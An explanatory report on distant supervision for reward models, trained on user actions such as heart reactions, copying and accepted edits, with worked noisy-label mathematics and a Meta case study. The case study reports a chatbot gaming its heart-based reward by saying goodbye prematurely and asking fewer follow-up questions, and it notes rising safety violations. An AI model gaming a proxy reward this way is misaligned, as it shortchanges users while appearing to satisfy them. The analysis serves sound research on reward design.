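# Distant supervision for reward models: user actions as a substitute for human judgement

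## Reward models and the labels they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants use that number as a training target for the policy, the language model that users interact with. The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can look at two answers and say which is better. A reward model is trained on many of these choices so that it can score answers nobody has looked at.

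The choices usually come from paid annotators who follow written instructions, but labels can also come from ordinary users. When someone taps a heart, copies an answer or types a complaint, the product records it, and a developer can write a rule that turns the record into a label. This is a form of distant supervision, which means labelling data by applying a rule to a source that exists for another purpose.

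### Fitting scores to choices

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it returns one number for a whole response. They then feed it comparisons, each made of a prompt, the response that an annotator chose and the response that the annotator rejected. Connecting numbers to choices requires an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has the score a and response B has the score b, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

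P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the annotator chooses A. The training loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

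Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a score means little on its own. A chosen response may also be incorrect, since the rejected one may have been worse. During training, how strongly a comparison raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, this is 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B. If the model is right to prefer A, a wrong label therefore changes the scores almost three times as much as a correct one.

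Logs seldom contain pairs of responses to compare, because a user normally sees one response and either does something the product records or does not. Developers can instead fit a classifier, which converts the score into a probability p that the response is good. The loss is −ln p if the label is positive and −ln(1 − p) if it is negative. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set up the problem this way in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. With pairs, subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes whatever the prompt itself adds to both. Single responses don't allow this subtraction, so if people copy cover letters more often than jokes, a classifier fitted to copying will give cover letters higher scores, whatever their quality.

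### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the policy by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) has a plain description of the loop: the policy receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

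average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities have changed, and β sets how heavily a change is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy optimized against it without restraint can score higher while its answers get worse.

A simpler method is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the product shows only the top-scoring one. The policy itself does not change. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring responses, Lambert calls the procedure rejection sampling, and he reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. However, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, uses the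 term "best-of-N" for a procedure with N = 4 that does update the policy using the top-scoring responses.

The winners can be picked separately for each prompt or from all the responses together. Lambert compares the two methods on a table of five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives five winners. Keeping the five highest scores in the whole table gives two winners for the third prompt (0.9 and 0.7) and none for the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6. The second method relies on comparing scores between prompts, which pairwise choices within a prompt do not determine.

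Some developers skip the reward model and reward the policy directly based on what users do. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used this approach to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Because the label is itself the reward, any error in it directly affects the policy's training.

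### Why developers turn to logs

Annotation is expensive and slow. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs around $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10, so a million would cost millions of dollars. Even a smaller contract of roughly $500,000 might take six weeks, and the buyer might discard much of the early data because of poor quality. Buyers have to book work in high-demand areas, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead.

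An AI model can replace a human annotator for less than a cent per judgement, so cost alone is not a reason to turn to user logs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. This supports keeping people involved, but it applies to annotators who were asked a specific question. Logs record the actions of people who were not asked anything, and it would be rash to assume those actions have the same low bias.

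Scale is a better argument for learning from user actions. ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to an article from United Nations University. Cursor's Tab alone handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from user interactions, turns them into reward signals, updates the model and tests it, all in about five hours. This speed matters because preference data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Logged responses meet this condition as long as the developer retrains quickly.

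Another motivation is to learn from users themselves. Han and colleagues object that annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and that their judgements may not match what everyday users care about. The Composer team makes the more practical objection that developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests whether users supply information that a capable model could not work out alone. It uses 1,000 samples from real conversations in which users had objected to a response. Two models revised each response, once with the objection in view and once without. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. An AI grader decided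 what counted as fixed, but its agreement with a human check on these conversations was weak (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The same researchers ran a cleaner test on 2,000 answers that a language model had deliberately damaged. The grader agreed well with people (0.81), and feedback again helped, raising the larger model's score from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. But the "user" in this test was the model that had planted the error, so it could describe the error exactly, while real users' objections are vaguer. The evidence that users know something useful is fairly good, but how much their feedback helps in ordinary conversation is much less certain.

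Useful information in a conversation does not guarantee a better model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) drew learning signals from two collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS. Using the content of the feedback, not just whether it was positive or negative, improved results on the short questions in the MTBench benchmark but not on the longer, more complex ones in WildBench.

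### What the log records

Logged actions fall into three kinds: volunteered ratings, by-products of use, and text that users write back.

Users volunteer ratings by pressing a button whose only purpose is to express a reaction, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart reactions to Meta's chatbot. Ratings are easy to interpret but scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give them, and points to earlier work in which frequent requests for ratings lowered satisfaction.

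By-products of use are things people do for their own reasons, such as copying an answer, accepting a suggestion, keeping an edit or coming back the next day. Search engines and recommender systems have long trained on clicks, the best-known by-product. Chatbot users seldom follow the links in an answer, so developers look for other signals. Cursor tracks whether an edit by Composer stays in the user's code. Chang and colleagues recorded people's mouse movements and, through webcams, the direction of their gaze while they read. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64% at predicting which of two responses a reader preferred, where guessing would give 50%. The result shows that reading behaviour carries some information about preference, but the readers were paid crowd workers instructed to read and compare, and the signal may be weaker for distracted users.

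Users' written replies are the most informative of the three and the hardest to process. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort them into five categories: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. Users can explain in a reply what went wrong, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But a language model must first find the feedback in the conversation and classify it, and that model makes mistakes.

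Much of the literature divides the same material into "explicit" and "implicit" feedback, but authors disagree about what belongs in each category. Han and colleagues call heart reactions implicit. Chang and colleagues count thumbs ratings as explicit and cite the heart-reaction paper as an example of explicit feedback. Wang and colleagues also count ratings as explicit, yet they list "liking" with copying and sharing among the proxies that implicit feedback provides. Liu and colleagues count what users write in their next message as implicit. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) reserves "implicit" for what a system infers from a user's actions and classifies direct edits to the output as "corrective" feedback. Readers can therefore learn very little about the data from the word "implicit" in a paper's title, so it is safer to name the action.

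### The true label and the observed label

Whatever user action the developer logs, the log never contains the true label, which is whether the response is good by the standard the reward model is meant to capture. The developer instead uses a rule to derive an observed label from the log, for instance "positive if the user copied the response, negative otherwise".

The true label depends on a standard that somebody has to choose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe was a failure by that user's standard, but it may have been fine by the standard of everyone who might ask for a pasta recipe. They had a model sort real feedback by whether it should apply to all users asking the same question, and only 47.9% met that criterion.

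Even with the standard settled, the true label and the observed label can differ. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, reads a correct answer and leaves. The true label is positive, but the observed label is negative because the user copied nothing. If the reward model had given this response an 80% chance of being good, the loss under the true label would be −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, and training would raise the score slightly. Under the observed label, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and training pushes the score down four times as hard as the true label would have pushed it up.

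The loss function works the same way whether a label comes from human judgement or a user action, so nothing in the mathematics shows whether the label measures quality. Lambert lists page-viewing time, closing a tab and repeating a question among the proxies that developers may adopt without examining how the measurement will interact with its original setting once they train on it and deploy the result. A developer who trains on user actions and treats the model's output as a measure of quality is making assumptions about what users do, why they do it and which response they were reacting to. Those assumptions may not hold.

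## How distant supervision labels data without annotators

Researchers developed distant supervision for relation extraction, the task of finding facts in text and storing them in a form a database can hold. *An Overview of Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (Hogan, 2022) gives the example of Wikipedia's article on Noam Chomsky, which says he was born in Philadelphia. A relation extractor takes a sentence that names both Chomsky and Philadelphia, identifies how they are related, and outputs the triple (Noam Chomsky, born in, Philadelphia). Search and question-answering systems use large collections of these triples.

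Training a relation extractor used to require people to mark relations in text by hand. One standard collection contained 16,771 examples from just over 1,000 documents. Classifiers trained on such collections tended to be biased towards the kind of text in them. Databases already held millions of facts, but not the example sentences a classifier needs.

### From a database to a training set

In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) used facts from Freebase to label sentences from Wikipedia articles. Freebase was a free online database that drew on Wikipedia's tables, specialist sources and users' edits.

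The procedure starts with a pair of names that Freebase links, such as Virginia and Richmond, which have the relation "location contains". A program searches the articles for sentences that name both places, such as "Richmond, the capital of Virginia", and labels each one as an example of "location contains". Nobody checks whether the sentence expresses that relation. The Richmond sentence does, but Freebase also lists Nantes as a place in France, so the program gives the same label to "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France". That sentence is about a royal decree and doesn't say where Nantes is.

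The program then extracts features that describe how the two names appear in each sentence. One kind of feature records the words between the names, their parts of speech and up to two words on either side. Another records the grammatical path from one name to the other. The program pools the features from all the sentences that mention the same pair, so each training example is a pair of names with all its features.

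Pooling helps because single sentences are often ambiguous. The phrase "Steven Spielberg's film Saving Private Ryan" would be just as natural if Spielberg had written or produced the film. A second sentence might describe Saving Private Ryan as "directed by" Spielberg without mentioning that it is a film, and people also direct organisations. Neither sentence is enough to establish that Spielberg is the film's director, but together they make it very likely.

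Finally, Mintz and colleagues fitted a logistic regression classifier, which learns how strongly each feature indicates each relation. The classifier also needed examples of unrelated pairs, so the team took a random 1% of the pairs that Freebase did not connect, accepting that Freebase might have missed some of these relations. Many pairs of places appear with "the capital of" between them, so this feature becomes good evidence for "location contains". The wording of the sentence about the Edict of Nantes hardly ever recurs, so it has little influence. When the classifier later processes "Vienna, the capital of Austria", the matching features count as evidence that Austria contains Vienna.

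The team used 1.8 million relation instances, covering 102 relations and 940,000 people, places and other entities. They trained a classifier on 800,000 Wikipedia articles and used it to look for new facts in 400,000 others. It extracted 10,000 facts that were not in Freebase, with an estimated precision of 67.6%, meaning that about two thirds were correct. The estimate comes from human checks on samples from the ten most frequent relations, and precision varied widely between relations. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked facts for each relation, it was 91% for people's birthplaces, 46% for film directors and 42% for county seats. An error rate of one in three is too high for adding facts to a database unchecked, but the team reached this precision without hand-labelled training sentences.

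The paper's central assumption is that if two entities stand in a relation, any sentence that names both *might* express it. Hogan makes the stronger assumption that all such sentences do. The program labels sentences as if the stronger version were true, since it treats the sentences about Richmond and Nantes alike. The classifier can succeed even if many of the sentences don't express the relation, provided that the ones that do have more in common than the ones that don't.

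### Older databases and emoticons

Hogan credits Mintz and colleagues with coining the term "distant supervision" for relation extraction, but the idea was older. They compare their method to bioinformatics work by Craven and Kumlien, who in 1999 trained programs to extract biological facts from "weakly labeled" text. Mintz and colleagues also describe their method as an extension of the one in *Learning Syntactic Patterns for Automatic Hypernym Discovery* (2004) by Snow, Jurafsky and Ng, two of whom later worked on the Freebase paper.

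A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "author" is for "Shakespeare". Snow and colleagues collected noun pairs from more than 6 million sentences of news text and labeled them using WordNet, a dictionary-like database that arranges words by meaning. This gave them 14,387 pairs in which one noun was a hypernym of the other and 737,924 in which neither was. Their rule for negative labels was stricter than the one for Freebase. WordNet had to contain both nouns and list neither as a hypernym of the other in any of their senses, so a word's absence from WordNet never produced a negative label.

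The resulting classifier did better than WordNet, the database that had labelled its training data. On 5,387 pairs that people had labelled by hand, the best version had an F-score of 0.36, against 0.23 for the best classifier built directly on WordNet. (The F-score combines precision with the share of true pairs found, and 1 is perfect.) The people who labelled the test set agreed with each other at 0.83, so the classifier still had a lot of room to improve. One likely reason it beat WordNet is that it could recognise a hypernym from the wording of a sentence even if WordNet did not list the pair. Developers who train reward models on user actions likewise hope that the model will outperform the source of its labels.

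In these examples, the labels came from databases that people had compiled to record facts. In a 2009 Stanford University project report, Go, Bhayani and Huang used something closer to a logged action. To classify the sentiment of tweets, they treated emoticons as the labels, with ":)" for positive and ":(" for negative. According to necromuralist's *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*, a set of notes on the report, they gathered 800,000 tweets of each kind and removed the emoticons from the training text. Otherwise the classifier could have learned to look for the emoticons and ignore the words. The dataset is still available as Sentiment140, and TensorFlow's *sentiment140* lists 1.6 million tweets for training and 498 for testing.

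People typed those emoticons to talk to their followers, not to label data, so the label comes from the user's own action, as it does when a user copies an answer.

A developer can misread such an act even when it seems easy to interpret. Boia, Faltings and colleagues used a study with live users to test whether emoticons repeat the sentiment of a tweet's words or carry the sentiment themselves. The emoticons' sentiment agreed substantially with that of the whole tweet, but with that of the accompanying words only slightly more often than chance. In the tweet "Monday again :(", for example, the emoticon correctly labels the whole tweet as negative, but the words that remain after a developer removes it are neutral. Boia and colleagues conclude that training on the words around emoticons is unlikely to give the best results.

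### Why wrong labels need not ruin a classifier

Labels that are only slightly better than chance may sound useless, but under certain conditions a classifier can still learn the right ranking from them. Let q(x) be the chance that an item x is truly positive. Let h be the hit rate, the chance that a truly positive item receives a positive observed label, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that a truly negative item receives one. An item can get a positive label in either of two ways. It may be truly positive and labelled correctly, which has probability h·q(x), or truly negative and labelled wrongly, which has probability f·(1 − q(x)). Adding the two gives

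P(observed positive) = h·q(x) + f·(1 − q(x)) = f + (h − f)·q(x)

In relation extraction, x could be a sentence and q(x) the chance that it expresses the relation. *Distant Supervision from Knowledge Graphs* (Smirnova, Audiffren and Cudré-Mauroux) describes two sources of labeling error. Databases are incomplete, so some sentences that express a relation receive a negative label, which lowers h. Two related names can also appear together only because they belong to the same topic, which raises f.

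If h and f are the same for every item, the formula is linear in q(x), and it slopes upwards when h is greater than f. An item that is more likely to be truly positive is then also more likely to receive a positive label, so a classifier that predicts the observed labels well will rank the items correctly, even though it was trained without true labels.

Suppose users copy 10% of good responses and 2% of bad ones, so h is 0.10 and f is 0.02. The table shows three responses and the scores a perfectly fitted classifier would give them. Each score is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

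| Response | Chance that it is good | Chance that the user copies it | Score fitted to true labels | Score fitted to copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.092 | 2.20 | −2.29 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.068 | 0.41 | −2.62 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.036 | −1.39 | −3.29 |

The rule mislabels nine out of ten good responses, yet A still ranks above B, and B above C.

The probabilities do need reinterpreting, because all three are below 10% and a cut-off of 50% would reject every response. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) that constant error rates change the best classifier only by moving this cut-off. The correct cut-off is halfway between f and h. In the example it is 0.06, which accepts A and B and rejects C. Developers can get the same effect by weighting each copied response by 0.94 in training and each uncopied response by 0.06, so that the rare positive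 labels count almost 16 times as much as the negative ones.

A developer who knows h and f can also recover the true probability by subtracting f from the observed probability and dividing by h − f. For B, this is (0.068 − 0.02) / 0.08, or 0.6. But measuring h and f requires some true labels, which the log doesn't contain. A ranking avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing either rate.

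The spacing between the scores also changes. With true labels, A scores about 1.8 above B, and B about 1.8 above C. With copying as the label, the gaps are 0.33 and 0.67. This doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the responses. It can matter in reinforcement learning, where a gain in score has to outweigh the KL penalty. Because the gap between A and B is smaller, training pushes the policy less strongly from a decent answer toward a very good one, unless the developer reduces the penalty.

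Noisy labels also increase the amount of data needed. Natarajan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained with a loss that corrects for the noise. The part of the limit that depends on the noise is proportional to 1 / (h − f), and for linear classifiers it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. In the copying example, h − f is 0.08, so this part is 12.5 times as large as it would be with perfect labels, and offsetting that would take about 156 times as many examples. The limit is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast, but it helps explain why large logs are so attractive.

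The method also works in experiments, at least under favourable conditions. Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset after corrupting 40% of the labels. However, they flipped the labels at random and at fixed rates, so the data met the theory's main condition by design. User logs may not meet that condition.

It is also possible that h does not exceed f. If h equals f, the line is flat and the labels contain no information about quality, however many there are. If f is greater than h, the ranking reverses, which could happen if users mostly copied bad answers, for instance to paste them into a complaint.

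Constant error rates are sufficient for a correct ranking, but not necessary. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) found that when the rates vary from item to item, the order can change, but it survives if the errors are concentrated on borderline items and meet a further technical condition. They had human annotators in mind, who make more mistakes on hard cases. In one test, they flipped 30% of the labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly for digits that were easy to confuse, and an ordinary linear model still classified 94% of new images correctly. It is much less clear that user actions follow this pattern, because a user's reasons for copying an answer may have little to do with how hard it is to judge.

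Developers may try to correct for variation between items by estimating how likely each one is to receive a positive label. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that, for the correction it studies, multiplying all the estimates by the same wrong factor leaves the best ranking unchanged. But its analysis indicates that other errors can have a greater effect when the estimated probability is close to zero, which is a concern for volunteered ratings because they are so scarce.

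### Five assumptions

Applying the method to user logs and trusting the resulting ranking involves five assumptions, most of which correspond to a part of the equation.

1. A positive label sits on the right item. The sentence about the Edict of Nantes received a label that belonged on some other sentence about Nantes and France. Mistakes like this raise f, and if f reaches h, nothing is left to learn.

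2. No label means negative. Freebase did not list every fact, and users do not react to every good response. Each missed positive lowers h. The ranking can survive a very low h, as it does in the copying example, but only if the misses are spread evenly.

3. Errors do not depend on content. The equation guarantees the order only if h and f are the same for every item. If they differ, as with cover letters and jokes, collecting more data will only make the classifier more confident in the wrong order.

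4. The source records the thing wanted. Freebase listed birthplaces, and Mintz and colleagues wanted to extract birthplaces. A copied answer shows that somebody had a use for the text, while the developer may want to know whether it was accurate. A reward model could then predict copying perfectly and still be a poor guide to accuracy.

5. The data do not react to the learner. Nobody rewrote the Wikipedia articles to suit the classifier of Mintz and colleagues. A policy trained on a reward model does produce new text in pursuit of a higher score, and users then react to that text. Values of h and f that held for the old responses may not hold for the new ones.

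## A reward model trained on heart reactions

Meta's work on heart reactions shows how well these assumptions hold in a working product. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions, trained a policy against that model and tested the policy on users of the Meta AI chatbot. They call the method reinforcement learning from user feedback. Their paper gives enough detail to trace some of the policy's odd behavior to the training labels.

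### Choosing the heart

Meta AI users can react to a response by holding a finger on it and picking an emoji. Han and colleagues wanted an action that was common enough to supply training data, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice often begins with "vibes", so they compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings each predicted retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot.

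A logistic regression controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts the user sent on the first day. If the share of a user's first-day responses that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same increase in the share that received a thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a 10-point increase in the thumbs-down share went with 7% lower odds. These differences are modest. If 40% of otherwise similar users came back, about 42% of those with the extra hearts would.

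Ten percentage points is also a very large change for an action that follows only about 0.1% of messages. A more serious weakness is that the regression compares users, while a reward model has to compare responses. People who already enjoy talking to a chatbot may give more hearts and also return more often, even if no particular response brought them back. The figures also don't clearly favour hearts, since a thumbs-down predicted leaving almost as strongly as a heart predicted staying. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because, in the samples they read, hearts tended to go to encouraging, positive responses.

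### From reactions to a classifier

The training set had one million examples. Each contained a response, the prompt before it, up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label, which was 1 if the user had given the response a heart and 0 otherwise. A million ordinary messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised the share of hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples. If the sampling depends only on the label, this multiplies every response's odds of a heart by about 111 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

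The team started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 language model and replaced its output layer with one that returns the probability of a heart reaction. They call the result P[Love], and this report calls it the heart model.

Because no two examples shared a prompt, the team worried that the classifier would struggle to tell good responses from bad ones to the same prompt. They tested this on Anthropic's Helpful dataset, in which annotators had compared pairs of responses. They kept one response at random from each pair and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at predicting annotators' choices than a standard reward model trained on the pairs, and the gap narrowed as the training data grew.

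The result is reassuring about the loss of pairing but not about much else, because every label in the test still came from someone who had read two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. With heart reactions, a user who leaves a response unmarked may not have judged it at all.

On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen response with a heart above a randomly chosen response without one 85% of the time. The two responses usually come from different conversations, so a model can do well partly by recognising the kind of conversation in which people give hearts.

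Han and colleagues also used the heart model to compare whole chatbots. They had ten versions of Meta's chat model, none of them trained to attract hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change it had produced in the rate of heart reactions in a live test. The correlation was 0.95. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99 by a standard calculation, but even the lower end is a strong relationship. The team says the approach also worked for several other user actions, though retention and other long-term outcomes can be much harder to predict.

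### Three rewards

The team trained the policy, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, by combining the heart model with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. One scored helpfulness and the other penalised unsafe responses. The team used instructions and reasoning problems as prompts for the helpfulness model, adversarial requests for the safety model, and prompts from real users for the heart model.

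Training moved the policy towards the best of four responses to each prompt, with a KL penalty. A run took about 10,000 steps and used 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs for one to two days.

The team trained three variants, called baseline, moderate and aggressive. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. The team randomly assigned each user to one variant and recorded hearts on at least one million prompts per variant.

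| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

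### How much better was the chatbot?

Both variants received more hearts, as the heart model had predicted. The moderate variant's 9.7% gain is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts. The interval for the aggressive variant's 28% gain is 187 to 374. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, although the team assigned users, not prompts, to the variants. One enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. With considerably wider intervals, the moderate variant's gain might not be distinguishable from zero, though the aggressive variant's could still be.

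Another problem is that the team reports hearts per message, which can rise just because conversations get shorter. Both variants trained on hearts tended to close conversations. If a user gives a heart only to the last response, the rate is 20% in a conversation with five responses and 25% in one with four. The paper doesn't report hearts per user, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from shorter conversations.

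*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating interactive systems, describes a related problem with live tests, where a model can improve its average by changing which prompts users send, for example by suggesting easier follow-up tasks. A warmer chatbot might likewise attract more of the personal conversations in which people give hearts. This can't fully explain Meta's results, because heart rates also rose within categories of use, with the largest increases in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

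Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate variant and 16% for the aggressive one, but these are percentages of a reward model's average score, and no person rated the responses. The percentages are also arbitrary, because adding 100 to every score would shrink the 16% decline to about 0.25% without changing the difference between any two scores. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better measure because it converts score differences into preference rates. The aggressive variant's average score is 0.25 below the baseline's, which means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate variant, the figure is about 52%. These are rough conversions of averages, but they suggest a noticeable loss of helpfulness for the aggressive variant and a slight one for the moderate variant.

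Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points for the moderate variant and 1.3 for the aggressive one. According to the paper's introduction, hearts increased by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which overstates how well safety held up. The later sections acknowledge a trade-off.

### Why farewells multiplied

The most visible change was in tone, with responses becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their average length hardly changed. The team had checked beforehand that the heart model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), so longer responses would have done little to raise the policy's reward.

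They had no such protection against farewells. The share of responses containing "bye" almost tripled in the moderate variant and almost quadrupled in the aggressive one. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive variant said goodbye each time. Farewells were most common when the prompt was unclear or contained no real instruction.

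Users often ended a good conversation by giving a heart. Chatbots also tend to say goodbye at the end of a conversation, so farewells and hearts often appeared together in the training data. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Hearts made up 10% of the training set, so a message with "bye" had a roughly 20% chance of receiving one. A classifier that predicts hearts well therefore has to give such messages higher scores.

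A farewell usually came after the user had got what they wanted, and did not cause their satisfaction. The policy could write "bye" at any point, even if the user was not satisfied or ready to leave.

Choosing the best of four responses can spread such a habit quickly. If 0.72% of responses contain "bye" and the four are independent, at least one will contain it about 2.8% of the time. A selector that always picked a response with "bye" when there was one would make the word about four times as common in a single round. The aggressive variant's rate was also 2.8%, but this is a coincidence, since the real training ran for many rounds and had other rewards and a KL penalty.

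The same pattern in the data probably explains why both variants asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A response that ends with a question invites another message, so it is less likely to be the last in the conversation and receive the closing heart. In one pair of replies to a user having a bad day, the higher-scoring reply left out the closing question and offered a list of resources.

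Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive variant, because the moderate one did not repeat its farewells. That definition seems too narrow, since the moderate variant also said "bye" more often and asked fewer questions, both habits learned from the same labels. The team chose hearts for their correlation with retention, so it is awkward that the resulting chatbot was quicker to end conversations. They acknowledge a possible conflict with long-term engagement, but the published results of the live test do not include retention.

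### Facts and refusals

The team read responses that had received hearts and found three common types: encouraging messages, messages that ended a conversation on a positive note, and factual answers that users appeared to think were correct. The heart model learned the first two well. Its highest-scoring responses were often warm and emotional, and many were farewells. The model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

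This weakness is not surprising, because users who ask a question often don't know the answer and can give a convincing mistake the same heart as a correct reply. When both get hearts, the classifier isn't trained to distinguish them.

The heart model also sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down, even if it was right to do so. The team tried filtering such examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this made only a marginal difference. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the model was predicting hearts accurately. Users do give fewer hearts to refusals, and removing some examples doesn't change that. The team kept the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to protect valid refusals.

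### Hearts compared with Freebase

The heart model and the relation extractor of Mintz and colleagues have the same basic design.

| | Relation extraction | Heart reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Freebase, a database of facts | Meta AI's log of user reactions |
| Item to label | A sentence that names two entities | A response and the conversation before it |
| Rule for a positive label | Freebase links the two names | The user gave the response a heart |
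| Rule for a negative label | Freebase does not link the two names | The user did not give a heart |
| What the developer wants to know | Does the text express the relation? | Did the response satisfy the user? |
| Use of the classifier | Finding new facts | Scoring responses to train a policy |

The largest difference is in the last row. A relation extractor's mistake adds a false fact to a list, where someone can find and remove it, whereas a mistake by the heart model changes how the chatbot talks to everyone.

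Each of the five assumptions can be restated for hearts. Some further evidence comes from Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), whose later report, *CharacterFlywheel*, covers the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict user actions, including hearts and thumbs-up, and found several biases in this kind of model.

1. The heart belongs to the response it is attached to. Here hearts have an advantage over Freebase, because the user picks the response and no program has to guess by matching names. But the user may be reacting to the whole conversation. Han and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and Nie and colleagues found that their models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

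2. A response without a heart is bad. Wang and colleagues write a positive label as the product of two conditions: the user likes the response, and the user acts on it. Suppose that half of all responses are good and that only good ones receive hearts. A heart rate of 0.1% then means that 1 in 500 good responses gets one, and about 450,000 of the 900,000 negative examples in Meta's training set would be good responses. Nie and colleagues saw a systematic version of this. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a useful clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the model learned to prefer long answers to questions.

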